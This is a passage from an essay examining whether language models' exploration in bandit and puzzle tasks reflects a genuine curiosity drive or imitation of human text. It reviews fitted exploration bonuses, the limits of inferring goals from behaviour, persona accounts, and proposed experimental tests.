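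Suppose one machine has an estimated payout of 5 points with an uncertainty of 1, and another has an estimated payout of 3 with an uncertainty of 3. Ignoring any tendency to repeat choices, the second machine has a 52% chance of being chosen under the average parameter values fitted to people in the two-machine game. The chance is 96% under the values for DeepSeek-R1 and 37% under those for GPT-4o-mini without reasoning.

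The two-machine game lasted ten rounds with fixed average payouts, and the human data came from 45 people. The four-machine game lasted 300 rounds with average payouts that drifted over time, and the human data came from 31 people. The researchers varied how much the language models reasoned by asking some either to answer at once or to think out loud first, and by changing a built-in reasoning setting in others. In the table, the first number in each pair is for less reasoning and the second is for more. Points lost are relative to always choosing the better machine. UCB (upper confidence bound) is a standard algorithm that adds an explicit bonus for uncertainty.

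| Player | φ, two machines | φ, four machines | Points lost, two machines | Points lost, four machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.26, 0.11 | −7.98, −10.46 | 13.5, 12.7 | 3,599, 2,473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.11, 1.67 | −6.06, −2.76 | 11.0, 15.7 | 3,686, 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.22, 2.55 | −4.42, −3.46 | 10.9, 16.6 | 3,089, 1,678 |
| o3-mini | 1.20, 2.56 | −6.56, −4.19 | 11.9, 14.1 | 3,064, 1,804 |
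| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36, 1.10 | −4.19, −2.93 | 19.7, 15.7 | 2,551, 1,551 |
| People | 1.08 | 0.88 | 11.3 | 1,509 |
| UCB | 1.40 | −9.98 | 14.7 | 2,308 |

With two machines, reasoning raised the bonus for uncertainty in all five models, and the bonus exceeded the human level in three of them. Adding the bonus to a formula based only on payouts also improved predictions for some models. The typical probability the formula assigned to the model's actual choice rose from 0.70 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-R1 but stayed at 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini without reasoning.

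In the more complex game, which had four machines, the fitted bonus was negative for every language model. The researchers conclude that the models failed to direct their exploration effectively. But Gemini 2.0 Flash with reasoning lost about as many points as people did, so either a player can do well in this game without directed exploration, or the fitted bonus doesn't measure directed exploration properly.

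### A bonus that can have the wrong sign

The UCB result makes the second possibility likely. This algorithm always adds a bonus for uncertainty, but with four machines the fit gave it a φ of −9.98, lower than almost any language model's. The problem probably comes from the simulated learner, which assumes that payouts drift and so becomes less certain about a machine the player leaves alone. With the game's settings, the learner's uncertainty is about 2 points for a machine in constant use and rises to about 9 for one ignored for a long time. UCB assumes that payouts stay the same, so it has much less reason to return to ignored machines. The fit then treats its failure to return as an aversion to uncertainty.

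A language model that assumed fixed payouts would get a negative bonus for the same reason. The prompt in the four-machine game described the rewards as uncertain over time but didn't mention that the machines' average payouts would change. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* notes that both the language models and UCB committed heavily to the best-looking machine by about round 50, as if the payouts were fixed. The negative values may therefore show mainly that the models misunderstood the game.

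The size of φ can also mislead, because the formula multiplies φ by β. The researchers simulated a player who chose the best-looking machine on some rounds and a random one on the rest, with no bonus for uncertainty. The fitted φ was −4.5 when 10% of rounds were random and 27 when 90% were. But β was only 0.012 for the more random player, so the actual effect of uncertainty on its choices was 0.012 × 27, or about 0.3. Similarly, more reasoning moved o3-mini's φ from −6.56 to −4.19 in the four-machine game, but the product of φ and β barely changed, from −0.48 to −0.43.

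Even the human bonus depends on what else is in the formula. With four machines, it was 0.88 when the formula included the repetition term, but only 0.16 without the term, and 0.16 is hardly distinguishable from zero. Another formula in the same paper measures how quickly the random variation in a player's choices fades with experience. By that measure o3-mini explored too little, although its bonus for uncertainty in the two-machine game was larger than the human bonus.

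### Exploring to earn more

Even if these problems were solved and a language model clearly had a positive bonus for uncertainty, the bonus would be weak evidence of curiosity, because the models' instructions were to maximize total reward, and a player who cares only about reward should explore.

For example, suppose a player has ten choices left between two machines. The first is known to pay one point 60% of the time. The second is untried, and every payout rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Always choosing the first machine earns an average of 6 points. The player could instead try the second machine once, stay with it if it pays and go back to the first if it doesn't. The trial earns 0.5 points on average. If it pays, the second machine's expected rate rises to two thirds, so the other nine choices earn an average of 6 points. If it doesn't, nine choices of the first machine earn an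 average of 5.4. The average total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5.4 = 6.2 points, so the player should try the unknown machine despite its lower expected payout.

Fitting a formula to early choices like this one would produce a bonus for uncertainty even if the player had no interest in information for its own sake. On the last choice, the same player should take the known machine, because the information can no longer be used. Preferring the unknown machine on that choice would be stronger evidence of such an interest, but a single φ for the whole game mixes early and late choices.

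The models' written reasoning also refers to reward. In one example, Gemini noted that machine 2 had a slightly better average but chose machine 1, which it had played less, to get a better estimate of that machine's average reward. This is standard advice for slot machines with unknown payouts, and a model could have learned it from a textbook.

With two machines, reasoning increased the points lost by three of the five models. DeepSeek-R1, which had the largest bonus of all, lost 14.0 points, compared with 11.3 for people. A drive for information would make a model explore even when that lowers its reward, but so would applying textbook advice too heavily in a ten-round game or overestimating how much it could still gain.

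Both of the game's prompts also told the language model that it was a real human. This makes sense in a study of whether language models can stand in for people, but it explicitly asks the model to imitate them. So although Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost the same bonus as people in the two-machine game (1.10 compared with 1.08), the match isn't evidence against the imitation explanation.

### Models that hardly explore at all

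*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* describes much less flexible behavior. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model played space explorers who could visit planet X or planet Y to look for gold. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 trials. The models had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason first.

In one condition, both planets had gold 25% of the time. On the first trial, the models almost always chose X. At a sampling temperature of 0, the models made at least 80% of their choices on the same planet in 90% to 97% of runs. After finding nothing, the models switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time. This tendency to stay with one planet is not visible in the overall averages. In one setting, DeepSeek split its choices evenly between the planets across all runs, but individual runs varied so much that many must have stayed almost entirely with one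 planet.

None of the formulas for novelty, surprise or information gain would predict this, because a planet visited once or never offers more of all three than one visited fifty times. Exploring would also have made sense for a player who only wanted gold, since the models did not know that the planets were equally good. These results are therefore evidence against both a drive for information and competent exploration for reward, at least when the models answer immediately.

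The researchers fitted the reward-learning formula mentioned earlier and attribute the behavior to slow learning combined with almost always choosing the option with the higher learned value. But the fitted inverse temperature, although close to the upper limit of 5, is too low to reproduce the behavior. A player who keeps visiting X will learn a value of about 0.25 for it, while an unvisited Y stays at its starting value of 0. With an inverse temperature of 5, the player should still choose Y about 22% of the time. Reducing this to 3% would require an inverse temperature of about 14.

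The formula contains no term for position or for repeating the last choice, so the inverse temperature has to account for both. The models preferred X on the first trial, before they had learned anything about the planets, which suggests that at least a position term is missing. A tendency to continue the pattern in the transcript might explain the rest of the preference, since each new X makes the history look more like a list of Xs. The researchers suggest adding a term for repetition. Without one, the fit doesn't show whether the models returned to X because they valued it more or because they had chosen it before.

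Raising the sampling temperature to 2 made Gemini switch often, but didn't make its exploration useful. When one planet was clearly better, Gemini's average reward fell from 74 to 50 out of 100. About 2% of its answers were also invalid.

### The age of the evidence

All the language models in these fits date from 2024 or 2025. Pan and colleagues used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the December 2024 version of o1, and the experiments with two and four slot machines ran between March and August 2025. The models improved so quickly over this period that the weights fitted to them are a poor guide to what later models do. In Little Alchemy 2, o1 found five times as many elements as GPT-4o, though it was only four months newer. In the four-machine game, letting the same model reason first cut its losses by 31% to 59%.

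## Whether a better fit is evidence of a drive

Suppose a study compares information gain with a good imitation predictor on fresh panels, makes all the checks described so far, and finds that information gain predicts a language model's presses better. Many readers would conclude that the model has a drive to learn. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The drive-based formula predicts the model's choices better than the imitation predictor does.
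2. The best explanation for this is that the model has a drive.
3. So the model probably has a drive.

This is an inference to the best explanation, as when a mechanic concludes that a car's battery is flat because the car won't start. The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. A drive could be the most likely of eight explanations and still have a probability of only 30%, with the other seven sharing the remaining 70%.

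### How much a good fit rules out

A good fit supports a theory only if the theory could have fitted badly. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, complain that psychologists often ignore this condition. Readers also need to know which results the theory excludes, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether the theory would have fitted any other plausible result just as well. Roberts and Pashler could find no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. Critics offered six counterexamples, including Johannes Kepler's astronomy. *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* answers that Kepler's work was good practice because anyone could see which observations would have contradicted him.

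On the panel with buttons E, F and G, surprise ranks E first, information gain ranks F first, and novelty ranks G first. Any press therefore fits the loose claim that a language model "is curious", whereas the claim that it seeks information gain predicts that it will mostly press F. If the model pressed F on at least eight of ten such panels, random choice would be a poor explanation, since it would produce that result only 0.3% of the time. But if most people would also press F, the result wouldn't show whether the model was seeking information or imitating people.

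Some published fits were likely to support a curiosity model even if the players weren't curious. In Little Alchemy 2, for example, any player who avoided repeating combinations would probably have had a positive weight on "uncertainty".

### Many rewards behind the same choices

Even an excellent fit doesn't establish what the chooser values. Inverse reinforcement learning means trying to infer a reward from behavior, usually by assuming that the behavior is good at earning it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that a large set of rewards can make the same behavior optimal. For example, if every outcome is worth zero, all behavior is optimal. They suggest choosing a reward that makes the observed behavior outperform the alternatives by as much as possible. This gives a definite answer, but the researcher assumes the preference for such rewards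 rather than deriving it from the data.

A choice rule adds another assumption. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that most methods use one of three simple rules, which all treat the chooser as roughly optimal with some noise and are wrong in most real situations. The softmax is one of the three, under the name "Boltzmann rationality".

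Suppose the softmax is correct, and a player with an inverse temperature of 1 takes the left of two doors 80% of the time. The left door is worth 1.39 more to the player than the right one. The player may enjoy opening that door, or something in the room behind it, one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the room would have to be worth 1.54 to produce the same choices. We cannot tell these explanations apart from the player's choices between the doors unless the discount factor changes. If it falls to 0.5, perhaps because the game is more likely to end after each move, a player who enjoys opening the door still takes it 80% of the time, but one who enjoys the room takes it only 68% of the time.

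Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove more generally that if an agent chooses by a softmax-like rule, its behavior under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can identify its reward. The same approach could help separate valuing information for itself from valuing its later use. But the reward must stay the same across the two settings, and changing a language model's prompt could change what the model pursues.

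Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the chooser is roughly optimal. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into behavior. With no restriction on the planner, any reward is compatible with any behavior. Suppose a language model keeps pressing the blue button. Besides a desire for information, three odd accounts predict its presses perfectly:

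- The model wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that determines each press.
- The model wants, at each moment, to press exactly the button it presses.
- The model hates pressing those buttons and always does what it hates most.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't rule out the last two accounts, though most people would reject them as absurdly contrived. They measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any complete account has to generate the behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does only that, and each of the odd accounts is only slightly longer than that program. An account in which the agent seeks information competently is also about as short as one in which it dislikes information and systematically acts against its own wishes. The result depends on using a reasonable programming language.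 They also conjecture, mainly because human biases are so intricate, that sensible accounts of human behavior are more complex than the odd ones.

This conjecture may not apply to a formula as short as information gain with a softmax, where the first odd account is still a problem. A program that calculates information gain and presses the button with the highest value can be described equally briefly as "it wants information" or "it wants nothing and follows this rule." The imitation explanation resembles the second description because it proposes a process that produces curious behavior without valuing information for its own sake.

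The proof assumes an observer who knows everything about the behavior and nothing else, so it does not limit what researchers might learn from a model's internals or training. It does mean that the second premise needs support beyond the fit itself.

### Behaving as if

A description in terms of goals can predict a system's behavior well even when the system doesn't calculate anything. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) recalls an electrician explaining that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into a worse one. This was useful advice for protecting a water pump, but few people would take it as evidence that lightning wants anything.

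The tally of presses described earlier can be hard to distinguish from information seeking. Suppose one button has given red nine times out of nine, and another has given five reds and five blues. For the player with a uniform prior, another press would give an expected 0.055 bits of information on the first button and 0.058 bits on the second. A program that always presses the least-used button would choose the first, while the second is the better choice for an information seeker. But at an inverse temperature of 5, the information-gain formula gives the two buttons probabilities of 49.7% and 50.3%, so choosing the first is hardly evidence against information seeking. When one button has far fewer presses than the others, the tally and the formula usually agree. A researcher might notice the tally only by fitting it as a separate candidate.

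A drive also doesn't have to involve the formula. Hunger makes people eat even though they don't calculate an energy deficit. If a network had a crude signal of unfamiliarity that made it investigate new things across settings, for no further purpose, it would have a drive in the minimal sense even if it never computed information gain. Failing to find the exact quantity inside a model therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks a drive.

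### How far the result should move an opinion

The argument is easier to assess with probabilities. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that before the study, the probability that the model has a drive is 0.20. If it has one, the drive-based formula has a probability of 0.8 of fitting better. If the model is only imitating, the formula should ideally lose, but the imitation predictor is a weak proxy for what the model absorbed from human text. Suppose the formula therefore still fits better with probability 0.6. When it does fit better, Bayes' rule gives:

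P(drive | better fit) = (0.8 × 0.20) / (0.8 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.80) = 0.25

The study raises the probability of a drive only from 0.20 to 0.25, because its result was likely with or without a drive. If imitation alone had only a 0.1 probability of producing the result, the probability of a drive would rise to 0.67.

A researcher might try to reach the second figure by building a better imitation predictor, so that the drive-based formula is less likely to give the better fit if the model is only imitating. But people are often curious, so a predictor that reproduces their choices well could also fit better than the formula when the model does have a drive. The table includes this case, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1.

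| Comparison | Chance the formula wins if there is a drive | Chance it wins if there is only imitation | Probability of a drive if the formula wins | Probability of a drive if imitation wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak imitation predictor | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Strong imitation predictor | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Choices on which the explanations clearly differ | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.05 |

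If a strong imitation predictor wins, the probability of a drive falls only from 0.20 to 0.16, because a model with a drive much like human curiosity would often match that predictor's predictions. Even with the weak predictor, the probability falls only to 0.11. Concluding from such a result that imitation "explains away" a model's curiosity is the same mistake as announcing a drive. To reach the last row, the study needs choices for which a drive and imitation would lead to different behavior.

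A large margin between the predictors doesn't remove the problem. If the information-gain formula beats an imitation predictor by 20 points of log-likelihood, the choices are about 485 million times as probable under the formula. But this ratio compares the formula with only one imitation predictor. It would be just as large if the model were imitating and the predictor had missed something important, such as a preference for certain labels.

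Repeated wins can also mislead. Ten independent wins, each 1.33 times as likely with a drive as without, would raise the probability of a drive from 0.20 to 0.82. But if the researcher uses the same weak imitation predictor on ten similar panels, the formula gains the same advantage each time. After the first win, the next nine are likely whether or not there is a drive, so the probability stays close to 0.25.

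### If successful prediction is all there is

Dennett would question the search for a hidden cause behind the fit. In his intentional strategy, we treat a system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. He holds that a system really does have beliefs if this strategy predicts its behavior reliably and in great detail. By the same reasoning, a language model would have a drive if attributing one were the best way to make sense of its behavior, so inferring a drive from successful prediction would be close to applying a definition.

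Dennett's view requires an attributed desire to add predictive power. He considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Attributing this belief and desire to it correctly predicts that it won't move, but he rejects the example because everyone already knew that. A language model that visits planet X on nearly every trial is a similar case. Attributing a love of planet X to it would predict its choices well, but so would observing that it repeats itself.

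Dennett also imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. He argues that they would still miss something real if they didn't notice that many different movements count as ordering the same shares. A base model that predicts each press as the next word of a transcript may be like the Martians. If so, then on Dennett's view, a better fit from the base model than from information gain wouldn't show that there was no drive. It would be more relevant to compare information gain with other goals, such as pleasing the user or finishing a task. Dennett accepts that two such interpretations could be about equally good, in which case there may be no fact about which is right. He thinks this hardly matters in practice for people, but it could matter more for a system whose behavior changes with its prompt.

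*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests a version of this criterion for beliefs. The researchers asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, judging who is the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They inferred a hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the strongest models, the method also worked in new areas and with unfamiliar ways of posing a decision.

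This is good evidence that it is useful to describe those models as having beliefs. It is little evidence about desires, because the prompts specified which decision to make and often how bad each mistake would be. A comparable result for curiosity would be that a single preference for information, estimated on panels, also predicted choices among rooms and activities when nobody had set a goal.

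Success on a single panel shouldn't be enough even for someone who shares Dennett's outlook. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that philosophers who define beliefs and desires by behavior have to consider all of a system's behavioral tendencies. That standard is hard for language models to meet because their beliefs, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), are less stable than those of people or animals and change easily with context.

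Dennett argues that rich behavior limits what can be going on inside a system. This is his best reply to the obvious objection that a perfect mimic of a curious person would count as curious. A simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train just as well, so its internal states have little to do with heat in particular. As engineers add eyes that recognize shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to shop for cheap fuel, the same internal organization could do fewer and fewer other jobs. Consistent investigation across very different environments would likewise restrict the possible mechanisms, whereas pressing one of three buttons, like turning on a boiler, restricts them very little.

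### If the computation decides

Amayuelas and colleagues hold that whether an agent is curious depends on its computation. They illustrate this with two agents that study a new material. The first generates a variety of hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and records the failures. The second predicts what each experiment would show under each competing hypothesis, runs the most informative experiment and updates its hypotheses. Both agents act, observe and remember, but only the second chooses experiments for what it will learn. If the first agent happened to run the same experiments in the same order, its behavior would look equally curious.

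This is a strong argument against inferring a drive directly from a fit, since an outside observer might see both agents make the same choices. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that even passing their behavioral tests wouldn't show where or how a system makes its predictions. They also distinguish investigating a given subject from deciding what is worth investigating, which they require only for what they call open-ended curiosity. A panel of buttons can hardly test open-ended curiosity, because the designer has already decided what there is to learn.

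A computational standard needs a rule for which computations count. Requiring the exact formula seems too strict, as the example of hunger suggests, while accepting a simple tally may be too lenient. Training raises a second difficulty. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't make a deployed agent curious, because their definition requires improvement during the current episode, and the agent's weights changed only in earlier episodes and stay the same while it acts. Such training could still produce a drive in the minimal sense, just as evolution could give an animal a drive long before it was born.

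The best reply from the standard's defenders to critics who find it too demanding is that researchers can easily follow it by saying which requirements a system meets and leaving the rest open. A study that found only a better fit could then report that the model chooses as an information seeker would, without calling it curious.

### Whose curiosity it would be

Any curiosity in the text may belong to a character the model is playing. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to an improvising actor. The model maintains a range of characters that would fit the conversation so far and narrows the range as the conversation continues.

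Suppose a prompt is equally compatible with two characters, a curious explorer who would press blue 90% of the time and a dutiful clerk who would press it 10% of the time. The first press is blue with probability 0.5. If it is blue, the probability that the character is the explorer rises to 0.9, and the probability that the next press is blue rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, even if there is nothing new to learn from the button. A researcher who fits a curiosity formula to these presses could mistake the emergence of a character for a growing interest in blue, and an average over many runs would describe neither the explorer nor the clerk.

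According to later accounts, assistant personas should be more stable. If post-training selects and refines one Assistant, as Marks and colleagues propose, that character could be curious in much the same way across many tasks. It is less clear whether anything besides the character has goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views, including one in which an outer agent controls the Assistant to pursue its own goals. Anthropic leaves open whether post-training also gives models goals beyond producing plausible text, or agency separate from that of their characters.

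*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* offers a more precise way to ask whether a preference belongs to the underlying model. The researchers let a model reason for a while, then made several copies of the conversation and asked the model separately in each copy what it believed. Beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so a belief can belong more to a particular conversation than to the underlying model. Researchers could likewise check whether a preference for information persists across conversations and characters.

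A defender of the drive explanation can reply that the network, not the character, produces the text, so whatever makes the Assistant investigate must be a process inside the network. If that process seeks information across situations and for no further purpose, it fits the minimal definition even if it is also part of portraying someone. The best answer from the persona side is that staying in character is the further purpose. An actor playing a hungry man eats on stage because the script requires it, and will stop if the director changes the scene.

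### When imitation needs the same computation

Dennett's thermostat example supports the earlier suggestion that imitating a curious character in a new environment may involve the same calculation as a drive. Fewer shortcuts can produce the imitation if it succeeds in more varied environments.

The argument depends heavily on how good the imitation is. On a small panel, a tally of presses is enough for a good imitation. Centaur may use a shortcut in a somewhat richer task, since in one group's tests its own exploration was less humanlike than its predictions.

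A model could also compute what would be informative without seeking it, just as a crime novelist can work out which painting a thief would steal without wanting it. The model might estimate information gain only to predict a character's next action. But the novelist only writes about the theft, whereas an agent connected to a real environment carries out the action it predicts. Its estimate therefore influences what it investigates, and the remaining disagreement is about whether it investigates for the information itself or to portray the character. For such an agent, imitation might explain where the drive came from without showing that there is none.

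### Why the inference works better for people

Few readers object when psychologists use similar fits to describe human curiosity, because nobody relies on the fits to establish that people are curious. Infants explore before they can understand a story about an explorer, and animals without language explore too. People also say they are curious, and others recognize the feeling from their own experience.

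In the probability example, suppose the starting probability that a person has some drive to learn is 0.95. The weak comparison, with likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.6, raises it only to 0.96. The fit adds almost nothing to the case for a drive, but it can still help identify what the drive aims at. The experiments that compared novelty, surprise and information gain in people addressed that narrower question.

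Human observers also make assumptions that they didn't learn from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, and conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions may work well for other people, who are similar to the observer, but may not work for language models. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) says that if a person produced the same text as a language model, we would assume the person wanted to give a helpful answer. He asks whether the same is true of the model, and exactly which action it is performing. Pressing blue could be an attempt to find out what blue does or to write a suitable next line.

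Much of the evidence available for people is missing or hard to interpret for language models. A model has no period of exploration before it encounters human language. Its statements about being curious may repeat what people and fictional robots say about themselves. It also has no evolutionary history that would give researchers a prior reason to expect a drive to learn. Reinforcement learning could provide such a reason, but researchers would need to know which kinds of attempt the developers rewarded and how the model behaved before and after that training.

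## Data that would separate a drive from imitation

To separate a drive from imitation, researchers need data on choices for which the two explanations make different predictions. They also need to know whether their methods can detect a drive at all. Published studies include parts of the necessary tests, but nobody appears to have combined them or tried them on models whose origin is certain.

### Crossing information with human expectations

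In most writing about curious people, the characters investigate what they understand least, so the informative option is also the likely continuation of the text. A crossed design separates informativeness from likelihood by including some choices where human text favors the more informative option and others where it favors the less informative one.

For example, a researcher gives a language model a choice between opening a plain wooden drawer and opening a humming black box with a warning label. According to a log, a previous visitor opened the box forty times and found the same brass coin each time, but opened the drawer twice and found two different objects. Opening the drawer would provide more information, but a story would probably continue with the box. In other sessions, the researcher swaps the two histories, so the box is both the more informative choice and the more likely one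 in a story.

The table gives invented rates at which a model might choose the more informative option.

| What determines the choice | Text favors the informative option | Text favors the other option |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | 70% | 70% |
| Text only | 70% | 30% |
| Both | 85% | 55% |

In the last row, the log-odds of choosing the informative option are 1.73 and 0.20. Half of their sum, 0.97, measures the effect of information, and half of their difference, 0.77, measures the effect of text. An assistant could easily show both effects, so the researcher should estimate each one.

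To find out which choice human text favors, the researcher needs the best available imitation predictors, and each must be given the whole log. Given a log describing forty identical coins, a base model may also assign the drawer the highest probability. Both explanations then predict the drawer, so the choice is not a critical trial.

Selecting critical trials can introduce a bias. If one base model gives the drawer a probability of 10%, the low figure may reflect what people write or only that model's error, and selecting trials with low figures also selects for such errors. A second base model and a new group of people should therefore also favor the box. Even then, the assistant may be better than its base model at noticing what is informative, and so better at imitating a clever investigator.

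A prompt that tests for a drive must not ask for exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents no task in three environments, but its prompt told them to explore freely and gather as much useful information as possible in up to 100 steps, so their coverage measures how well they followed that instruction. A test for a drive should make both options equally useful, as Amayuelas and colleagues propose. It should also tell the model that the session ends after the next choice, so that the information has no later use. A habit learned when information was useful might still carry over to this last choice, but a habit that operated across many situations would be hard to distinguish from a drive.

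Asking the model why it chose the drawer is a poor substitute for the crossed design. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), 92% of reasoning models' written reasoning mentioned exploration. But the strength of the intent to explore expressed in that reasoning was unrelated to how rare or novel the models' choices were, and only weakly related to how much new ground those choices covered.

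### Invented symbols and rules

Black boxes and drawers appear in many stories, so a model may choose them by familiar associations. It can't do this if the options are instead a "dax" and a "blicket" that follow rules made up for the experiment. The model's preference for information should survive this change if it comes from a drive, and disappear if it comes from imitation based on those associations.

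Exploration should also carry over to new situations if a model has learned to imitate a general strategy for exploring. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network only to predict the actions of an expert experimenter. The expert changed each of five variables in turn, observed how they influenced one another, and then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. In the training records, variable D never influenced variable E. When the network later ran its own experiments in systems where D had the strongest influence on E, it discovered this influence and achieved nearly the best possible score.

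In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment once on each marked variable and ignore the others, even for combinations of variables that never occurred in training. This shows that sensible experiments in a new environment don't rule out imitation. The routine is still simple, though, so the result doesn't show that imitators can work out which experiment is most informative without a cue. Lampinen and colleagues also found that Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, could generalize experimental strategies to new cases when given a few examples with explanations.

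A network can even explore without having seen any exploration. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained a transformer to name the best action after reading some past interactions with a task. The transformer chooses each action roughly as often as that action is likely to be the best. If it gives one slot machine a 60% chance of being the best and another a 40% chance, it plays the second about 40% of the time and learns about it, although nothing in its training rewarded learning. A researcher can detect this process by including an informative option that certainly isn't the best, because an information seeker will still try that option and this network won't.

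In the original version of Molinaro and colleagues' potion task, players made 144 free choices of which potion to attempt and then took an unannounced test. People brewed correctly on 40% of the free choices and 64% of the test questions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the free choices but worse on the test, because they had mostly repeated what already worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly perfect test scores on the potions available during play. The conclusions held in another version that replaced the names of potions and ingredients with invented words, so the meanings of the names don't explain the differences. Gemini's broad learning is the most interesting case for a follow-up, but a model imitating a diligent student might learn just as broadly.

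Little Alchemy 2 would be a natural game to scramble because success depends heavily on the meanings of the words. Experimenters could replace the familiar names with invented ones, or shuffle them at random so that "water" follows the recipes for "metal". If a model keeps combining water with seeds after repeated failures, it is relying on what the words usually mean rather than learning from the results.

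However, a scrambled game can hide a real drive. When Brändle and colleagues scrambled the game for people, the players could not tell which elements would be empowering. The researcher should therefore write new recipes that follow a rule players can discover. Suppose there are 20 elements in four families, the ending of each element's name marks its family, and the families determine which elements combine. There are 210 pairs of elements but only ten pairs of families, so ten well-chosen attempts are enough to learn which combinations work. A player who seeks information will try each pair of families once, while a player who only avoids repetition will often try new pairs of elements from pairs of families already tested.

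Invented devices can also separate control from variety. Empowerment, as Yiu and colleagues describe it, requires both. A dial whose ten settings each produce a different tone offers both, but a button that plays one of ten tones at random offers only variety.

All of these tests need a competence check. If a model ignores the informative option, the researcher should run the same game again and instruct the model to learn as much as possible. If it then chooses well, it understood the game but did not favor information when free to choose. Otherwise, it did not understand the game, so its free choices are not evidence about a drive.

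### The same choices before and after post-training

A researcher can test where the preference for information comes from by giving the same transcripts to a base model and to the checkpoints saved after each stage of post-training. If the preference comes from human text, the base model should already show it when the transcripts have a suitable header. If it comes from reinforcement learning, it should appear or grow sharply in the checkpoint saved after that stage.

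Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, made such a comparison for a different behavior. They tested four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to see whether it made more confident predictions on its own text than on text by other models. The base model showed almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference appeared only when the text was in the assistant's turn. After training on pairs of answers, it appeared everywhere, and reinforcement learning then widened it. Most of the change therefore came before reinforcement learning, so a new preference in an assistant need not come from rewarded attempts.

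Their result also reveals a problem for the curiosity test. If the final checkpoint wrote the transcripts, it may choose more decisively than the others because it is reading its own text, so a neutral program should write them instead. Post-training can also sharpen every preference at once. If it tripled all log-odds, a model that chose the informative option out of two 55% of the time before post-training would choose it 65% of the time afterward, and 45% would become 35%. Sharpening can't move a preference across 50%, so a change from 45% to 65% would be much better evidence of a new preference than a change from 55% to 65%.

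A new preference might still come from imitation. The example conversations used in supervised fine-tuning may show an assistant investigating things, and the model may have learned to copy it. For open models such as Olmo 3, researchers can search the published training examples for this behavior, and can also use a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning. A base model's failure can also mislead, because the model may be unable to follow a long log. Researchers can check this by testing whether it predicts the next results in the log, since it may not obey an instruction to explore.

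### Changing the character

On the persona view, the preference belongs to the character the model is portraying. A researcher can test this by keeping the log and the options fixed and changing only the sentence at the top of the prompt that describes the character. The character might be an inventor who can't leave a puzzle alone, a clerk who dislikes surprises, or a ship's cook with no stated attitude to puzzles or surprises.

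If the model chooses the informative option 80% of the time as the inventor, 50% as the cook and 20% as the clerk, the character description mostly determines its choices. If the rates are 80%, 75% and 65%, something else contributes. But a model with a drive could suppress it to play the clerk well, and the stable rates could also come from a model without a drive that plays every role badly and behaves like its usual Assistant character.

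A better trial gives the character two options that suit the role equally well. Suppose the clerk has to file a letter, and either of two trays is acceptable. The log shows exactly what happens to letters in the left tray but leaves the outcome for the right tray uncertain. The model can choose the right tray without breaking character, so a curiosity drive should still affect its choice. If the model is imitating, it should do what a base model expects of such a clerk, which is probably to choose the familiar tray.

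Molinaro and colleagues told GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as the university students in the original experiment. This had only small and inconsistent effects on which potions the models chose. But the prompt's description of the students didn't say how curious they were, so the results don't show whether playing a curious or an incurious character would change the models' choices.

Changing the character can also change how consistently a model chooses. When Asvin G. and Lindsey tested one Llama model with eight characters, its predictions were most confident when the same character had written the text it was reading, and this confidence was highest for the default Assistant. A weaker preference in the clerk's sessions may therefore reflect general uncertainty. To check, the researcher can include choices unrelated to information, such as which of two sums is correct, and see whether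 those also become less consistent.

### Changing the estimate inside the model

The tests so far don't change anything inside the model. A stronger test is to change its internal estimate of how informative an option is and see whether its choices change. The researcher records the model's internal activity just before many choices. Half of the choices offer a lot of information and half offer little, with similar wording and equal numbers of past presses in both halves. The difference between the average activity in the two halves gives a direction. During new choices, the researcher adds or subtracts activity along this direction, a method called activation steering.

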